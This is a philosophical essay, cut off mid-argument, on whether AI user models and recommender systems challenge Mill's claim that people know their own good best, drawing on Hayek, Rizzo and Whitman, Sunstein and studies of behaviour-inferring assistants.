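# Do people know their own good best, and do AI user models prove otherwise?

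## What the claim says and what an AI user model is

Paternalism means interfering with a person, or steering them, without their consent and for their own good. One of the oldest arguments against it is that people know their own circumstances and their own good better than any outsider does, so outsiders who interfere will usually do more harm than good. John Stuart Mill gave the argument its best-known form in *On Liberty* (1859). Several writers have asked whether it still holds now that software keeps detailed records of individuals and predicts what they will click, buy, say or want. A Dutch research project, iHub's *Do algorithms know better?*, starts from the premise that such software challenges the liberal idea that individuals "know best".

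Suppose Ruth tells her AI assistant that she wants to leave her teaching post for a better-paid sales job at a textbook publisher. The assistant has three years of her messages, calendar entries and questions, and it predicts that she will regret the move within a year. In Cosmos Institute's *Brave New Nudge* (2026), Brendan McCord describes a similar system that steers people through career moves and much else, and "knows what you'll regret".

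According to The New World's *Everyday philosophy on knowing yourself*, Netflix's recommendations to a woman named House fitted her bisexuality before she recognised it herself, and Spotify offered her a playlist labelled "sapphic". One such story proves little, because plenty of people who are neither gay nor bisexual watch and listen to the same things. We would need to know how many of them received the same recommendations to judge the software.

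Ruth's statement may not conflict with the forecast. She said what she wants now, and the forecast is about how she will feel next year, so both could be right. Much of the dispute over AI and paternalism depends on whether "knowing one's own good" means knowing what one wants now or knowing how one will feel later.

### Paternalism

Gerald Dworkin's *Paternalism*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defines an act as paternalistic towards someone if it meets three conditions: it interferes with the person's liberty or autonomy, the person has not consented to it, and whoever does it acts only because they believe it will improve the person's welfare or otherwise promote the person's interests, values or good.

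All three conditions matter once software is involved. If Ruth asked for the forecast, she consented, so giving it to her isn't paternalistic. Suppose instead that the assistant moves the publisher's advertisement down her search results without telling her, because its designers want to spare her a mistake. It is unclear whether this interferes with her liberty, since she can still scroll down and find the advertisement. Dworkin concedes that interference is the hardest condition to define. *Internal and External Paternalism* uses a wider version that also counts interference with a person's decision-making. That version suits this subject better, because software that acts on a prediction about someone will more often steer that person's choices than forbid any.

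The condition about motive rules out many cases. A recommender system is software that ranks items for a user by predicted responses such as clicks, viewing time or ratings. If a company tunes one to keep Ruth watching so that it can sell more advertising, the company may be doing something wrong, but it is not being paternalistic. Where the motive is Ruth's good, that motive belongs to the company, employer or government that set the software up, so it doesn't matter whether the software believes anything.

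Dworkin also separates weak paternalism from strong. A weak paternalist will interfere with the means people choose when those means are likely to defeat their own ends; a strong paternalist will also interfere with ends that seem mistaken or irrational. His example is a man about to jump from a window. A weak paternalist may stop him if he expects to float down, but not if he is jumping because he thinks spontaneity is important. Ruth might not know that the publisher is close to bankruptcy, and someone who held her back for that reason would be correcting a factual mistake. They would be overruling her values if they held her back because they thought she ought to care less about money. An outsider could easily know more than Ruth about the publisher's accounts without knowing any more than she does about how much money should matter to her.

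### A person's good

A person's good, also called well-being or welfare, is what makes their life go well for them. It differs from what is morally good, since a donation to charity may be admirable and do nothing for the donor. Philosophers mostly sort theories of well-being into the three types Derek Parfit set out in 1984, although *Philosophical Taxonomies of Well Being* argues for a broader classification. The choice of theory affects who could know what Ruth's good is.

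Hedonists say that a person's good is the greatest balance of pleasure over pain. Only Ruth feels her pleasures, which gives her an advantage in judging today's. But she has to forecast next year's like anyone else, and an outsider with good records might forecast them better.

Desire theorists say that a person's life goes well to the extent that they get what they want. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* attributes the view's current dominance to economists, who found pleasure hard to measure and turned to preferences that could be inferred from choices. On the simplest version of the view, a machine with a full record of Ruth's choices seems well placed to identify what is good for her.

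Objective list theorists say that certain things, such as friendship and knowledge, are good for people whether or not they enjoy or want them. Deciding what belongs on the list takes reflective judgement, and Ruth has no obvious advantage over a thoughtful stranger in that, though she still knows more about how her own friendships are going.

Desires can be uninformed, which complicates the desire theory in a way that matters a great deal for AI. The encyclopedia gives the case of an orphan who started training as a monk in early childhood. Offered work outside the monastery as a cook or a gardener, he chooses to stay because he has no conception of those other lives, though it seems possible that one of them would have been better for him. To handle such cases, some theorists look to informed preferences, meaning what a person would want if they had the relevant facts and reasoned without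 error. Ruth cannot find out her informed preferences by looking inward, since she lacks some of the facts, but an outsider who has them might be able to. The encyclopedia adds, however, that on a desire theory a person benefits only if they actually have the desire. If Ruth would want to stay in teaching were she fully informed, but does not want to now, then keeping her there satisfies no desire of hers. Anyone who says that it still benefits her has moved to an objective list theory and is using informed preferences only to find out what is on the list.

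None of these theories settles whether anyone may interfere. A person can consistently think that some things are good for Ruth whatever she wants and that nobody may impose them on her.

### First-person authority

Ruth's statement "I want this job" is an avowal, a sincere first-person statement of an attitude. Avowals have first-person authority, a standing that other people's statements about Ruth's mind lack. Philosophers disagree about what this standing amounts to. Doyle (2021), in *There's Something About Authority*, distinguishes it from two claims that philosophers often confuse with it. The first is that Ruth's beliefs about her own mind are more likely to be knowledge than her beliefs about other minds. The second is that she reaches her beliefs about her own mind by a method only she can use. Such a method could still be unreliable, which Doyle compares to having a bad witness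 who will talk only to her.

On Doyle's account, authority attaches to what people say. When someone states what conscious mental state they are now in, a hearer should presume that the statement is true. To set it aside, the hearer needs both evidence that it is false and evidence that supports an explanation of how the speaker went wrong. Suppose a friend who never drinks coffee says that he wants a cup. His habits are evidence against him, but the hearer should still take him at his word unless there is also reason to think that he is, say, drunk, confused or trying to fit in. This presumption doesn't cover claims about third parties. If the friend says that Tom is upset about last night's baseball, and the hearer knows that Tom has no interest in baseball, the hearer can reject the claim without explaining how the friend came to make it.

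A record of Ruth turning down every sales job for ten years is evidence that she doesn't want this one. By Doyle's standard, neither that record nor a bare probability from a machine is enough on its own, because neither explains how she has misread herself. This standard protects only claims about current conscious states, such as "I want this job", and not predictions such as "I will be happy there".

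A person can have authority in this sense and still be wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Knowledge* (2003) gives the example of Kate, who believes, on her therapist's word, that she distrusts her mother, though she in fact trusts her. According to the same entry, some philosophers think first-person authority comes from social practice. On their view, someone who answers "I believe that it's raining" with "no, you don't" has, in ordinary circumstances, misunderstood how such talk works. If they are right, better evidence about Ruth's mind would not by itself remove her authority over it.

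### User models

A user model is a machine's stored or learned representation of one person, which the machine uses to predict what that person will do, say or want. Examples include a recommender system's predicted ratings, an assistant's file of notes on its user, and a digital twin, which is a language model that receives data about one person and answers questions as that person would.

Razinsky (2023), in *Better than they know themselves?*, collects large claims that people make for such models, including the futurist Ray Kurzweil's prediction that Google will know its users better than their partners do and perhaps better than they know themselves. Razinsky finds several meanings of "better" in these claims. The software might know what a person wants sooner than the person does, take in more of their life, or be free of their biases. Some of the people quoted mean instead that the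 software has the power to influence people without their noticing. A model could be faster than Ruth and take in more of her life, yet still be no help in judging whether the job is good for her.

Razinsky describes the software as holding profiles, classifications, clusters and predictions, a description more sober than the slogans. Companies produce these from large amounts of data and use them for commercial and other purposes. The clusters often have no definable human meaning until somebody translates them into a phrase such as "a trustworthy worker". None of this requires asking the person for their reasons or their own account of what they did. On this description, "knows" is shorthand for a process that includes the company collecting the data and the people who interpret the output.

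A user model only makes predictions, so steering a person requires another tool. The one legal scholars discuss most is the Choice Engine, a term used by the Harvard law professor Cass Sunstein. *Brave New World?* (Sunstein 2024) defines it broadly as a tool that recommends options to people based on some information they give about themselves and their preferences. A shopper might ask for a laptop that costs under $1,200, weighs less than three pounds and runs for eight hours, and get a short list. That requires hardly any user model. The version that matters for paternalism is an AI tool that steers a person towards the option they would pick if informed and unbiased, while leaving the others open. Sunstein describes degrees of paternalism using the example of retirement plans. A moderately paternalistic engine makes plans with high fees harder to choose, for example by requiring extra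 clicks or asking whether the employee is sure. A highly paternalistic one forbids every plan except the one it rates best for the employee, or makes the others extremely hard to choose.

### The argument against paternalism, in steps

With these terms the old argument runs as follows.

1. Interfering with a person for their own good is right only if it is likely to make their life go better for them than leaving them alone would.
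2. An outsider is likely to achieve this only by judging the person's good better than the person does.
3. Individuals generally judge their own good better than outsiders do.
4. So an outsider's interference is generally unlikely to make the person's life go better.
5. So paternalism is generally wrong.

Step 3 is the epistemic premise, the one AI is supposed to refute. According to Sunstein in The New York Review of Books, Mill held it because outsiders lack the necessary information.

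The premise was in doubt before user models existed. Behavioural economists have documented for decades how people depart from perfect rationality. *Paternalism after behavioral economics* (Sunstein, 2026) describes how some theorists took these findings to support mandates and bans, others took them to support "nudges" such as warnings, reminders and automatic enrolment, and a third camp remained opposed to paternalism. But step 3 is a comparison, so evidence that Ruth judges badly doesn't refute it unless some outsider judges better. An official who knows only how the average teacher fares in sales may well judge worse. User models seem to supply the missing outsider, one with detailed information about Ruth in particular.

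McCord attacks the resulting argument in its boldest form, which is that freedom of choice rests on the claim that the chooser knows best, and that AI upsets this claim "by knowing better". He offers this as a summary of Sunstein (2026), in *Liberal AI*. Sunstein is more guarded in his own abstract. He credits Mill and Hayek with stressing the epistemic foundations of free choice, and proposes that Choice Engines help people overcome missing information and behavioural biases while leaving them a high degree of freedom.

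Even if step 3 is false, paternalism does not follow, because other arguments against it might still hold. The paternalist would also have to show that an outsider who knew Ruth's good perfectly would not use that knowledge to exploit her, and Sunstein himself warns of self-interested actors who would. Step 3 is also qualified by "generally", so it could still hold for jobs and marriages even if a model chose pension funds better than most people do.

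### Five things a person might know about themselves

"Ruth knows herself" could mean that she knows any of the following.

- Her present circumstances: for example, that her mother is ill and needs her at weekends.
- Her future behaviour: whether she would still be in the sales job after a year.
- Her future feelings: whether she would enjoy the work or regret having taken it.
- What she values: that she cares more about earning enough to support her mother than about having her evenings free.
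- What is good for her: whether taking the job would make her life go better.

Philosophers who write about self-knowledge usually mean knowledge of one's own mental states, so of these five they have mainly studied what a person values. Even among mental states, according to the encyclopedia, the leading accounts cover different ones, and pluralists hold that people know different states in different ways. There is no reason to expect someone who is good at one of the five to be good at the others.

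The five also differ in how we could check the answer. Future behaviour has an independent criterion, meaning a measure of success other than the person's own report at the time. We can wait a year and see whether Ruth has resigned. To check her future feelings, we can wait and ask her then. It is unclear what could outrank her sincere statement of what she values, and we cannot measure what is good for her until we have picked a theory of well-being.

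Step 3 is about the last item on the list, but the easiest successes of a user model to check are its predictions of behaviour. Inferring the first from the second requires extra premises. Suppose a model correctly predicts that Ruth will resign within a year. This would show that the job is bad for her only if she resigned because it went badly, rather than because it led to something better, and if the bad year outweighed whatever she earned and learned in it.

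### Four answers

Writers on the subject give four main answers to the question of whether AI defeats the argument.

- People know their own good best: the epistemic premise is still true, because nobody else has as much information about a person's life or as strong an interest in how it goes.
- Models now know better: the premise held while the only outsiders were officials and acquaintances, and user models have made it false or soon will.
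- Knowing one's values is not prediction: Razinsky holds that self-understanding differs in kind from anything an algorithm has, and Doyle's *Listening to algorithms* (2024) defends agentialism, the view that we know our own attitudes in a special way because we form them by judging reasons.
- Freedom never depended on knowing best: Kantians object to overriding an adult's decision however mistaken it is, and McCord argues that people develop judgement only by exercising it, so paternalism could be wrong even if step 3 were false.

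## The case that people know their own good best

Several separate reasons support the epistemic premise, step 3 of the argument against paternalism. They concern how much a person cares, what a person can notice, and the crude rules that outsiders have to use. Better data about Ruth would undercut some of these reasons but not others.

### Mill's three claims

In chapter 4 of *On Liberty*, Mill gives three reasons why society should not overrule adults in matters that concern only themselves.

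- Nobody else has as much interest in a person's well-being, apart perhaps from someone strongly attached to them.
- Even the most ordinary person has far better means of knowing their own feelings and circumstances than anyone else can have.
- Outsiders have to rely on general presumptions, which may be wrong, and which outsiders may misapply to the individual even when they are right.

A careers official who wanted to keep Ruth in teaching might assume that teachers who move into sales regret it. That could be false, or it could be true of most teachers but not of Ruth, who may dislike marking and enjoy travel more than most do.

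Caring more about a result doesn't obviously make someone a better judge. A patient cares more about recovering than the surgeon does but knows less about how to do it. Mill answers in *The Principles of Political Economy* that people with a direct interest in a result keep improving their means of getting it. He thought a government's access to information and power to hire the best talent would not make up for its weaker interest. But he was writing there mainly about industry and commerce, where people make similar decisions repeatedly and lose money when they get them wrong. Ruth will change careers once or twice in her life, so she gets little practice.

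Chapter 5 of *On Liberty* drops the word "generally" and makes a different, stronger claim, that only the person taking a risk can judge whether it is worth taking. If a man is about to cross a bridge that an official knows to be unsafe, and there is no time to warn him, the official may seize him and turn him back, because the man does not want to fall into the river. If there is only a danger of collapse, however, the official should warn him and let him go, because "no one but the person himself can judge" whether his reason for crossing justifies the risk. Mill excludes children, the delirious, and people too excited or absorbed to reflect. An engineer may know the odds of collapse far better than the man does, but the engineer doesn't know how much getting across matters to the man.

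### A claim about most cases, compared with outsiders

In the 1780s, Jeremy Bentham treated the question as a comparison between people and legislators. He granted the usual complaint that people know too little about themselves, but asked whether it was "so certain that the legislator must know more". Suppose, to use invented numbers, that people get 30 of every 100 career decisions wrong. They are better off deciding for themselves if officials would get 40 wrong, but if officials would get only 20 wrong, the claim that people know their own good best is false for careers.

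Mill calls the premise that people know their own good best sound "as a general rule", so a few counterexamples don't refute it, but it doesn't rule out all interference either. Officials who would get 40 of 100 decisions wrong if they made them all might still do some good if they could tell which cases they judge reliably and left the rest alone. The premise supports a presumption against interfering, which evidence about a particular kind of case can overturn.

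The comparison also depends on who the outsiders are. In the *Principles*, Mill had in mind a legislature passing one rule for everybody and a public official advising on a particular case.

### The exceptions Mill allows

In Book V, chapter XI of the *Principles*, Mill says the premise does not hold at all for young children and the insane, and he extends the exception to young people whose judgement is still immature. He refuses to extend it to women, whom the factory laws of his day grouped with children, because he thinks women are as capable as men of managing their own concerns.

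Mill's exception for education applies to ordinary adults. He thinks buyers are usually the best judges of goods that satisfy a physical want or a taste, and that no one can overrule a person about their own tastes. He does not think this holds for things that are useful because they improve a person's character or mind. He argues that the people who most need education tend to want it least, and would not know how to find a good one if they did. He concludes that a government may offer better schooling than people would ask for and may require everyone to be taught certain things, but may not dictate how or by whom.

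The orphan in the previous section, who stays in the monastery because he can't picture any other life, has the same problem as Mill's uneducated buyer. Neither can judge the value of something he would first have to experience. Mill accepts that in such cases someone else may know better, but he limits what that person may do about it.

The other important exception is for contracts that bind people for life or a long time, of which marriage was his chief example. The presumption in favour of individual judgement holds, he says, only when people judge from actual, and especially present, experience. It fails when they decide before they have any experience and cannot reverse the decision afterwards. His reasoning depends on what we can infer from someone carrying on. If Ruth is free to resign and is still selling textbooks after three years, that is some evidence that the job suits her.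 If a contract forces her to stay, we can infer nothing from her staying and very little from the fact that she signed.

Ruth has never worked in sales, so her view of the job isn't based on experience. By Mill's standard, her being able to leave makes up for this. His premise therefore applies better to people who can try something and change their minds than to people making forecasts, and he gives no reason to think that Ruth is especially good at predicting how she will feel in a year.

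### Hayek on knowledge of time and place

*The Use of Knowledge in Society* (Hayek, 1945) asks whether a central authority could plan an economy's production as well as many separate people planning for themselves. Hayek granted that a panel of well-chosen experts might command the best scientific knowledge. But the panel would lack "knowledge of the particular circumstances of time and place", such as which machine is standing idle, which ship is about to sail half empty, or which house has just come up for sale. Almost every person has some knowledge of this kind that nobody else has, and others benefit from it only if that person makes, or helps make, the decisions that depend on it.

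Hayek gives two reasons why having a planner collect the information would not work. A central authority has to work with statistics, which lump together things that differ in location and quality, and those differences may be what matters for a given decision. Circumstances also keep changing, so managers spend much of their effort on small adjustments that no plan could have specified.

Hayek thought the person on the spot also needs information from elsewhere. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and its users economise without needing to know the cause. Ruth can similarly learn from salaries what publishers will pay for sales staff, but she has no comparable guide to whether she would like the work.

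Hayek's 1945 essay does not use the term "tacit knowledge" (knowledge that a person uses but cannot easily put into words), though people often describe his point that way. He comes closer to the idea in *The Counter-Revolution of Science* (1952), in a passage that Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day* (2022) reprints. There he says that nobody can state a merchant's special knowledge in general propositions or acquire it once and for all, and that it may consist of a technique for finding out the circumstances. A merchant with such a technique learns many of the facts only by going about his business, so a planner who interviewed him beforehand would miss them.

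It is less clear how much of this applies to personal welfare. Ruth certainly has knowledge of time and place about her own life, but Hayek's argument is about using resources well. He does say that only individuals know how important their ends are to them, but he states this as part of the problem and doesn't argue for it, so his essay gives someone who doubts that Ruth knows her own priorities no reason to change their mind.

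### What a planner would have to know

In *The Knowledge Problem of New Paternalism* (2009), the economists Mario Rizzo and Glen Whitman use Hayek's argument to criticise paternalist proposals from behavioural economics, including taxes on fatty food, automatic enrolment in savings plans and cooling-off periods for purchases. Supporters such as Sunstein and Richard Thaler want to make people better off by their own standards, meaning their informed preferences, which here also assume that people don't lack willpower. Rizzo and Whitman accept for the sake of argument that people have such "true" preferences and that the findings about bias are correct, then list what a policymaker would have to know.

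1. The person's true preferences. Someone who refuses cake after lunch and eats it when hungry has made two choices, and the planner must know which of them reflects what the person really wants.
2. The size of each bias. Rizzo and Whitman cite a model of a tax on unhealthy food in which half the population has no self-control problem. If the other half discount everything later than the present by an extra 1 per cent, the best tax is 5.15 per cent. If they discount it by an extra 10 per cent, the best tax is 63.71 per cent.
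3. What people already do about their biases. A worker who tends to drink away his wages may walk home by another route or have his pay sent straight to the bank. A planner who measured his weakness in a laboratory would miss these precautions and correct too much.
4. How biases interact. Smokers may care too little about their future health and also overestimate the danger of smoking. They could even be smoking less than they would if they made neither mistake.
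5. How people will respond to being helped. In one experiment, researchers offered students a useful but inconvenient test of their abilities at night. Students who got no payment talked themselves into valuing the test more, and students whom the researchers offered $20 did not.
6. How all of this varies across the population. A single tax on potato chips will be too high for some people and too low for others.

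The fifth item is weaker than the rest in one respect. Rizzo and Whitman also argue that people who exercise less self-control in one area will lose some of it in others, but they rely on experiments about depleted willpower that psychologists have since had trouble repeating.

They make their best case on the first item. Suppose a man prefers $100 in two years to $85 in one year. A year later he takes the $85 instead, because he now values $100 a year away at only $80. He multiplies the later sum by 0.90 when he compares two future years, but by 0.80 when he compares now with next year. Economists call this pattern hyperbolic discounting and often treat the impatient choice as the mistake. But either of two changes would make him consistent. He could use 0.90 throughout, value the $100 at $90 a year earlier, and always wait, or he could use 0.80 throughout, value it at $80, and always take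 the $85.

Rizzo and Whitman argue that the patient choice is not necessarily the considered one. A dieter who breaks a promise and eats the tiramisu may be weak-willed, or may have only just realised how appealing it is. They also cite studies in which people's guilt about indulging themselves faded over the years while their regret about missed pleasures grew. A complete record of the dieter's choices would show both the patient and the indulgent ones, but not which to correct.

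This goes a little too far. By Rizzo and Whitman's own account, the worker who changes his route home shows anyone watching that he has a self-control problem. They answer that an observer still wouldn't know whether a stronger remedy was worth its drawbacks to him, and could find out only by offering him one and seeing if he took it. So they treat choices as the main evidence of what people want and give much less weight to what people say, because saying "I want to save more" is far easier than saving. A defender of first-person authority would object to giving people's own statements so little weight. Relying on choices also makes the premise easier to challenge than they may have intended, because other people can observe Ruth's choices, and her advantage was supposed to come from what they can't observe.

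Rizzo and Whitman cite a study of gifts by the economist Joel Waldfogel (2005) as direct evidence on who knows better. He asked people to value things they had bought for themselves and similar things that friends and relatives had given them. They valued their own purchases 10 to 18 per cent more per dollar spent. Most of the items were things like sweaters, books and CDs, whose owners soon find out whether they like them. The study has no independent measure of how good the choices were, because people rated their own purchases. It also leaves out decisions with delayed consequences, which worry paternalists most. Partners, and possibly grandparents, were an exception to the main result, choosing about as well as the recipients did. Mill also made an exception for people with strong attachments, though he was talking about how much they care. Waldfogel's results suggest that someone who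 cares and has watched for long enough can learn to choose about as well as the recipient, at least when buying things like sweaters and books.

Rizzo and Whitman anticipate the reply that planners should collect more information, and they say that much of it is unavailable "in principle". But the difficulties they describe are of very different kinds. They say that the relevant facts are local, vary from person to person and change from moment to moment. Such facts are hard to collect, but not impossible. They also say that much of the knowledge is tacit, so a man may be unable to explain what tempts him, but an observer might still learn it from what he buys. Only the problem of choosing between conflicting preferences seems impossible to solve with more data.

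In *The Unsolved Hayekian Knowledge Problem in Behavioral Economics*, Rizzo and Whitman read Sunstein as claiming that behavioural policy can already overcome these knowledge problems or plausibly could, and they deny that it has. Hands's *Libertarian Paternalism* (2021) supports their arguments about what policymakers can know.

### Which of these claims more data could weaken

More data most weakens the claim that Ruth knows her present circumstances better than anyone else. Hayek's planner was far away and worked from totals, whereas an assistant that processes her messages and calendar has records of her own life. She still knows things she has noticed but never written down, such as a change in how the head teacher speaks to her.

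These writers give little reason to think that Ruth is the best judge of her own future behaviour, and Mill's exception for long contracts comes close to denying it. The precautions people take against their own weaknesses would make a forecast based on laboratory results unreliable. They would affect a forecast based on Ruth's conduct over several years less, because that conduct already reflects her precautions. If a model predicted her resignation better than she did, Mill would need to change little of his argument.

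Ruth's future feelings are a harder case, because she has no experience of the sales job and an outsider might have records of hundreds of teachers who made the same move. A forecast based on those records is still a general presumption and could be wrong about her, but that risk should fall as the records allow a closer match to her. Rizzo and Whitman mention that the ideal tax on potato chips would be set separately for each person, and they dismiss this as obviously impractical. Their objection was reasonable for tax collectors in 2009, but software that deals with one user at a time has less need of a single rule for everyone.

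The claim about what Ruth values is the one that more data would weaken least. Data could correct her memory of past choices, but it would not tell an outsider how much the higher salary should count against her evenings now, which is the kind of judgement Mill reserved for the man at the bridge. Conflicting preferences, however, may be as hard a problem for Ruth as for the planner. If there is no fact about which of two rankings is really hers, then she doesn't know it either, and the planner's ignorance doesn't support the premise that she knows better. Someone defending her position would have to say that she settles which ranking is hers by making up her mind, which is different from having better information.

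An outsider who knew more about Ruth's circumstances and future feelings could correct some of her mistakes about what is good for her overall, but would still have to ask her, or guess, how to weigh the results. Mill's claim about interest also applies here, however much data the outsider has. A company could know a great deal about Ruth and care mainly about whether she renews her subscription.

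## How AI user models work, and the case that they know better

Recommender systems and AI assistants turn their records of Ruth into predictions, and how much the companies behind them can learn about her depends on how the software does this.

### From clicks to a ranking

A recommender system starts with a log of what users do. Each time a video service shows Ruth a title, it records whether she clicked, how long she watched, whether she finished, and whether she pressed the button that hides similar videos. In a table of this log with a row for each user and a column for each video, almost every cell would be blank, because each user has seen only a tiny part of the catalogue. The system predicts what would go in the blanks.

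A standard way of doing this, collaborative filtering, gives every user and every video a vector, a list of numbers. To predict a response, the system multiplies the matching numbers and adds up the results. In an invented example, Ruth's vector starts at (0.5, 0.5) and a documentary about saleswomen has the vector (0.8, 0.2). The predicted chance that she finishes it is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.50. She does finish it, so the correct value was 1 and the prediction was 0.50 too low. The training program then adds a small multiple of the documentary's vector to hers. If it adds 0.1 × 0.50 × (0.8, 0.2) = (0.04, 0.01), her vector becomes (0.54, 0.51) and the prediction rises to 0.534. The program also adjusts the documentary's vector, and it does the same for millions of other events. Real vectors are much longer, and large services usually feed them into neural networks instead of just multiplying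 them.

Nobody decides in advance what the numbers stand for. People who finish the same videos end up with similar vectors, so the model bases its prediction for a video Ruth hasn't seen largely on people who resemble her. Some personalised language models work the same way. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (Gârbacea, 2026) describes models that learn a vector for each user from past interactions and place users with similar preferences near one another.

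The service still has to choose what to show first. It typically predicts several responses to each video, multiplies each prediction by a weight, and adds the results to get a ranking score. Here are two videos Ruth might see, again with invented numbers.

| Video | Chance of click | Chance of finishing | Chance of hiding | Score with weights 1, 1, −1 | Score with weights 1, 4, −10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
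| "I Quit Teaching and Doubled My Pay" | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.36 | 0.30 |
| "A Year in Textbook Sales" | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.38 |

The weights 1, 1 and −1 put the boastful video first, while 1, 4 and −10 put the plainer one first, even though the predictions about Ruth are the same. People at the company choose the weights, or choose the target that another program uses to set them, and they couldn't work out which weights are best for Ruth from any amount of data about what she clicks. *Behavior Latticing* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that systems still normally aim at signals such as clicks, viewing time and likes, although researchers have found that this can leave users significantly worse off.

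### What an assistant remembers

The language model inside an AI assistant doesn't usually change when Ruth talks to it. For the model to use something she said last month, other software has to add that information to the text the model receives today. A typical memory system does this in four steps.

1. A language model picks out details from a conversation that seem worth keeping and rewrites them as short notes. When Ruth asks for help moving her marking because of her mother's hospital appointment, the note might read "Mother is ill; Ruth helps her at weekends".
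2. The system stores the note under Ruth's account, often with a vector that represents its meaning.
3. When she sends a new message, the system retrieves the notes that are most recent, that it has rated most important, or whose meaning is closest to the message.
4. It places those notes alongside her message, and the model reads both before it answers.

Any of these steps can go wrong. Ruth might ask whether to take a sales job that involves a lot of driving, and the system might not retrieve the note about her mother, because it doesn't mention jobs or driving. Giving the model everything might not help. Zhao and colleagues report that language models struggle to find meaningful patterns in large volumes of unstructured text, and tend to give generic answers or make things up. Gârbacea adds that models can take in only a limited amount of text, so developers have to summarise a user's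 history, which loses detail. An assistant with access to three years of Ruth's messages may therefore answer her question using half a dozen sentences about her.

Developers can also train a small set of extra parameters for each user, so that the model itself behaves differently for Ruth. Gârbacea expects the best systems to combine the two, using inserted text for immediate circumstances and training for stable preferences.

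Without any information about Ruth, an assistant is in much the same position as Mill's outsider. Developers commonly train assistants by asking people which of two answers they prefer and rewarding the model for the kind they chose. Gârbacea points out that if 60 per cent of those people prefer a direct answer and 40 per cent prefer one with careful qualifications, the training will favour directness for everybody. Someone in the minority on tone, length and level of detail gets an assistant that is wrong for them on all three. Memory and personal training are supposed to correct this.

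### Inferring motives from screenshots

Rankings and notes are mostly about what Ruth does and says. The claim that software knows her better than she knows herself requires more, such as an explanation of why she acts as she does. In 2024 Jon Kleinberg and colleagues called the gap between modelling someone's behaviour and modelling the mental state behind it the "inversion problem". Zhao and colleagues designed behavior latticing to narrow that gap. Their example is Amy, who is using ChatGPT to revise an academic paper.

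1. A language model turns the raw record into factual observations. One is that Amy asked for a more "theoretically grounded" draft and then rejected the result as too pretentious.
2. A reasoning model looks for observations from the same session that recur, contradict each other or are in tension, and suggests a motive that would explain them. An observation can support several explanations or none. Here the model infers that Amy wants to write faster with AI but that this conflicts with her strong personal voice.
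3. The model then does the same with the explanations from different sessions. It concludes that Amy wants to show theoretical sophistication and worries about seeming inaccessible. It attaches the supporting evidence and a note that this applies when she presents academic work.

In step 3, the model works from the explanations it produced in step 2, not the original record. This encourages it to look for deeper motives, but a misreading on Monday can then become part of the evidence for a claim about Amy's character. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a later version could use the general explanations to re-examine the observations they are based on.

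The test of behavior latticing used Dawn, a desktop program that took screenshots as people typed and clicked over at least four days. Nine participants gave 174 ratings of statements about themselves. Half the statements came from behavior latticing and half from General User Models, an earlier system that mostly reports facts and habits. The earlier system recorded that one participant used a particular website to time her work sessions. Behavior latticing inferred that she tended to turn to such tools only after her tasks had piled up.

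Participants rated the statements on a scale from −3 to +3. For revealing something important about who they were, the new statements averaged 1.17 and the older system's averaged −0.37. The older system's statements scored higher for accuracy, at 1.72 against 1.30. Zhao and colleagues conclude that their method gains depth without sacrificing accuracy, because the difference in accuracy was not statistically significant (p = 0.08). That conclusion is too strong, since a study with only nine participants could easily miss a real loss of accuracy.

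In a second test, 12 other people rated 140 actions that an AI agent might take for them. Dawn proposed half of the actions based on inferred motives, and a comparison agent proposed the other half based on facts about the task. One participant had a report to write and tended to switch between websites when she felt unsure. Dawn used that pattern to propose dividing the work into small tasks with scheduled breaks, while the comparison agent proposed an outline of the report. On a scale from 1 to 7, participants gave Dawn's proposals 4.60 for addressing their underlying needs and the comparison agent's 3.84, a statistically significant difference. They gave both sets 4.87 for usefulness on the immediate task.

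Some participants thought they had learned something about themselves. One said a therapist would have needed several meetings to reach the same conclusion. Another knew he checked his Instagram likes, coding rankings and peers' salaries, but had not connected these habits until Dawn presented them as signs that he judged himself by external measures.

Other statements were wrong. Dawn had observed one woman only during her spring break, so it described her as she was that week. It told a man that the time he spent cooking with friends was in tension with his research and was holding him back. He agreed about the tension but didn't think it was a problem. Dawn had described his week correctly, but it had also judged how he should value friendship and work, which is the kind of judgement a strong paternalist makes.

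Participants supplied all the ratings, so the study had no independent measure of whether Dawn was right. People can recognise an explanation as true without having thought of it before, so participants who agreed with Dawn may still have learned something new. But people also tend to accept plausible descriptions that would fit almost anybody, and participants did not rate statements about someone else, which would have checked for this. Any statement a participant called inaccurate counted against the system. The study could therefore show that a model helps people understand themselves, but not that it was right about someone who disagreed with it. Zhao and colleagues accept that an outside observer will never have access to some of a person's context.

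### Harari's version of the argument

In *Homo Deus* (2016), the historian Yuval Noah Harari made the popular case that a computer system could come to know people better than they know themselves. In his account, liberalism rests on the assumption that each person has a single, free inner self that nobody else can observe. He thinks trusting individuals on this basis made practical sense while no outsider had enough data or computing power to understand them. But he also thinks the life sciences have undermined the assumption, by treating organisms as algorithms and finding several competing processes where people imagined one self. If he is right, a system could gain this knowledge by monitoring those processes closely enough, and it would only have to make fewer mistakes than people do to take over their decisions.

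That last, limited point is sound, since Bentham also compared people's mistakes with the legislator's. Harari's examples are less convincing. One is the actress Angelina Jolie, who felt well but chose a double mastectomy in 2013 after her doctors used a genetic test to estimate her risk of breast cancer at 87 per cent. She could never have discovered that risk by introspection. But like Mill's man at the bridge after the engineer has told him the odds, she still had to decide what to do. Another woman with the same result might reasonably have chosen regular screening over surgery.

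### Sunstein's version

Sunstein begins his argument in *Brave New World?* with evidence that Rizzo and Whitman could have used. He describes three policies whose effects vary greatly from person to person.

- Calorie labels seem to change the choices of people with good self-control more than those of people who lack it, though the second group needs the help.
- Home energy reports save people money on average, and people will on average pay something to get them, but some would pay not to.
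- Graphic warnings on sugary drinks can also have less effect on people with self-control problems than on others, and the average person in a large sample would have paid about $1 to avoid seeing them.

A policy can thus improve the average person's choices while making people worse off overall. Rizzo and Whitman see these differences between people as a reason for planners to leave them alone, while Sunstein sees a reason to treat people individually, which he thinks AI can do. In *Choice engines and paternalistic AI* (2024), he expects Choice Engines to produce significant gains in money, health, safety or time.

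Put together from his work and from his critics' summaries of it, the case against the epistemic premise has five steps.

1. A user model can draw on a fuller record of what a person has done than the person can remember.
2. It can compare that record with those of many similar people, including some who have already made the choice that this person is facing.
3. It can use both to detect the particular biases that affect this person.
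4. It can then give different advice to different people, which answers the objection that outsiders know only averages.
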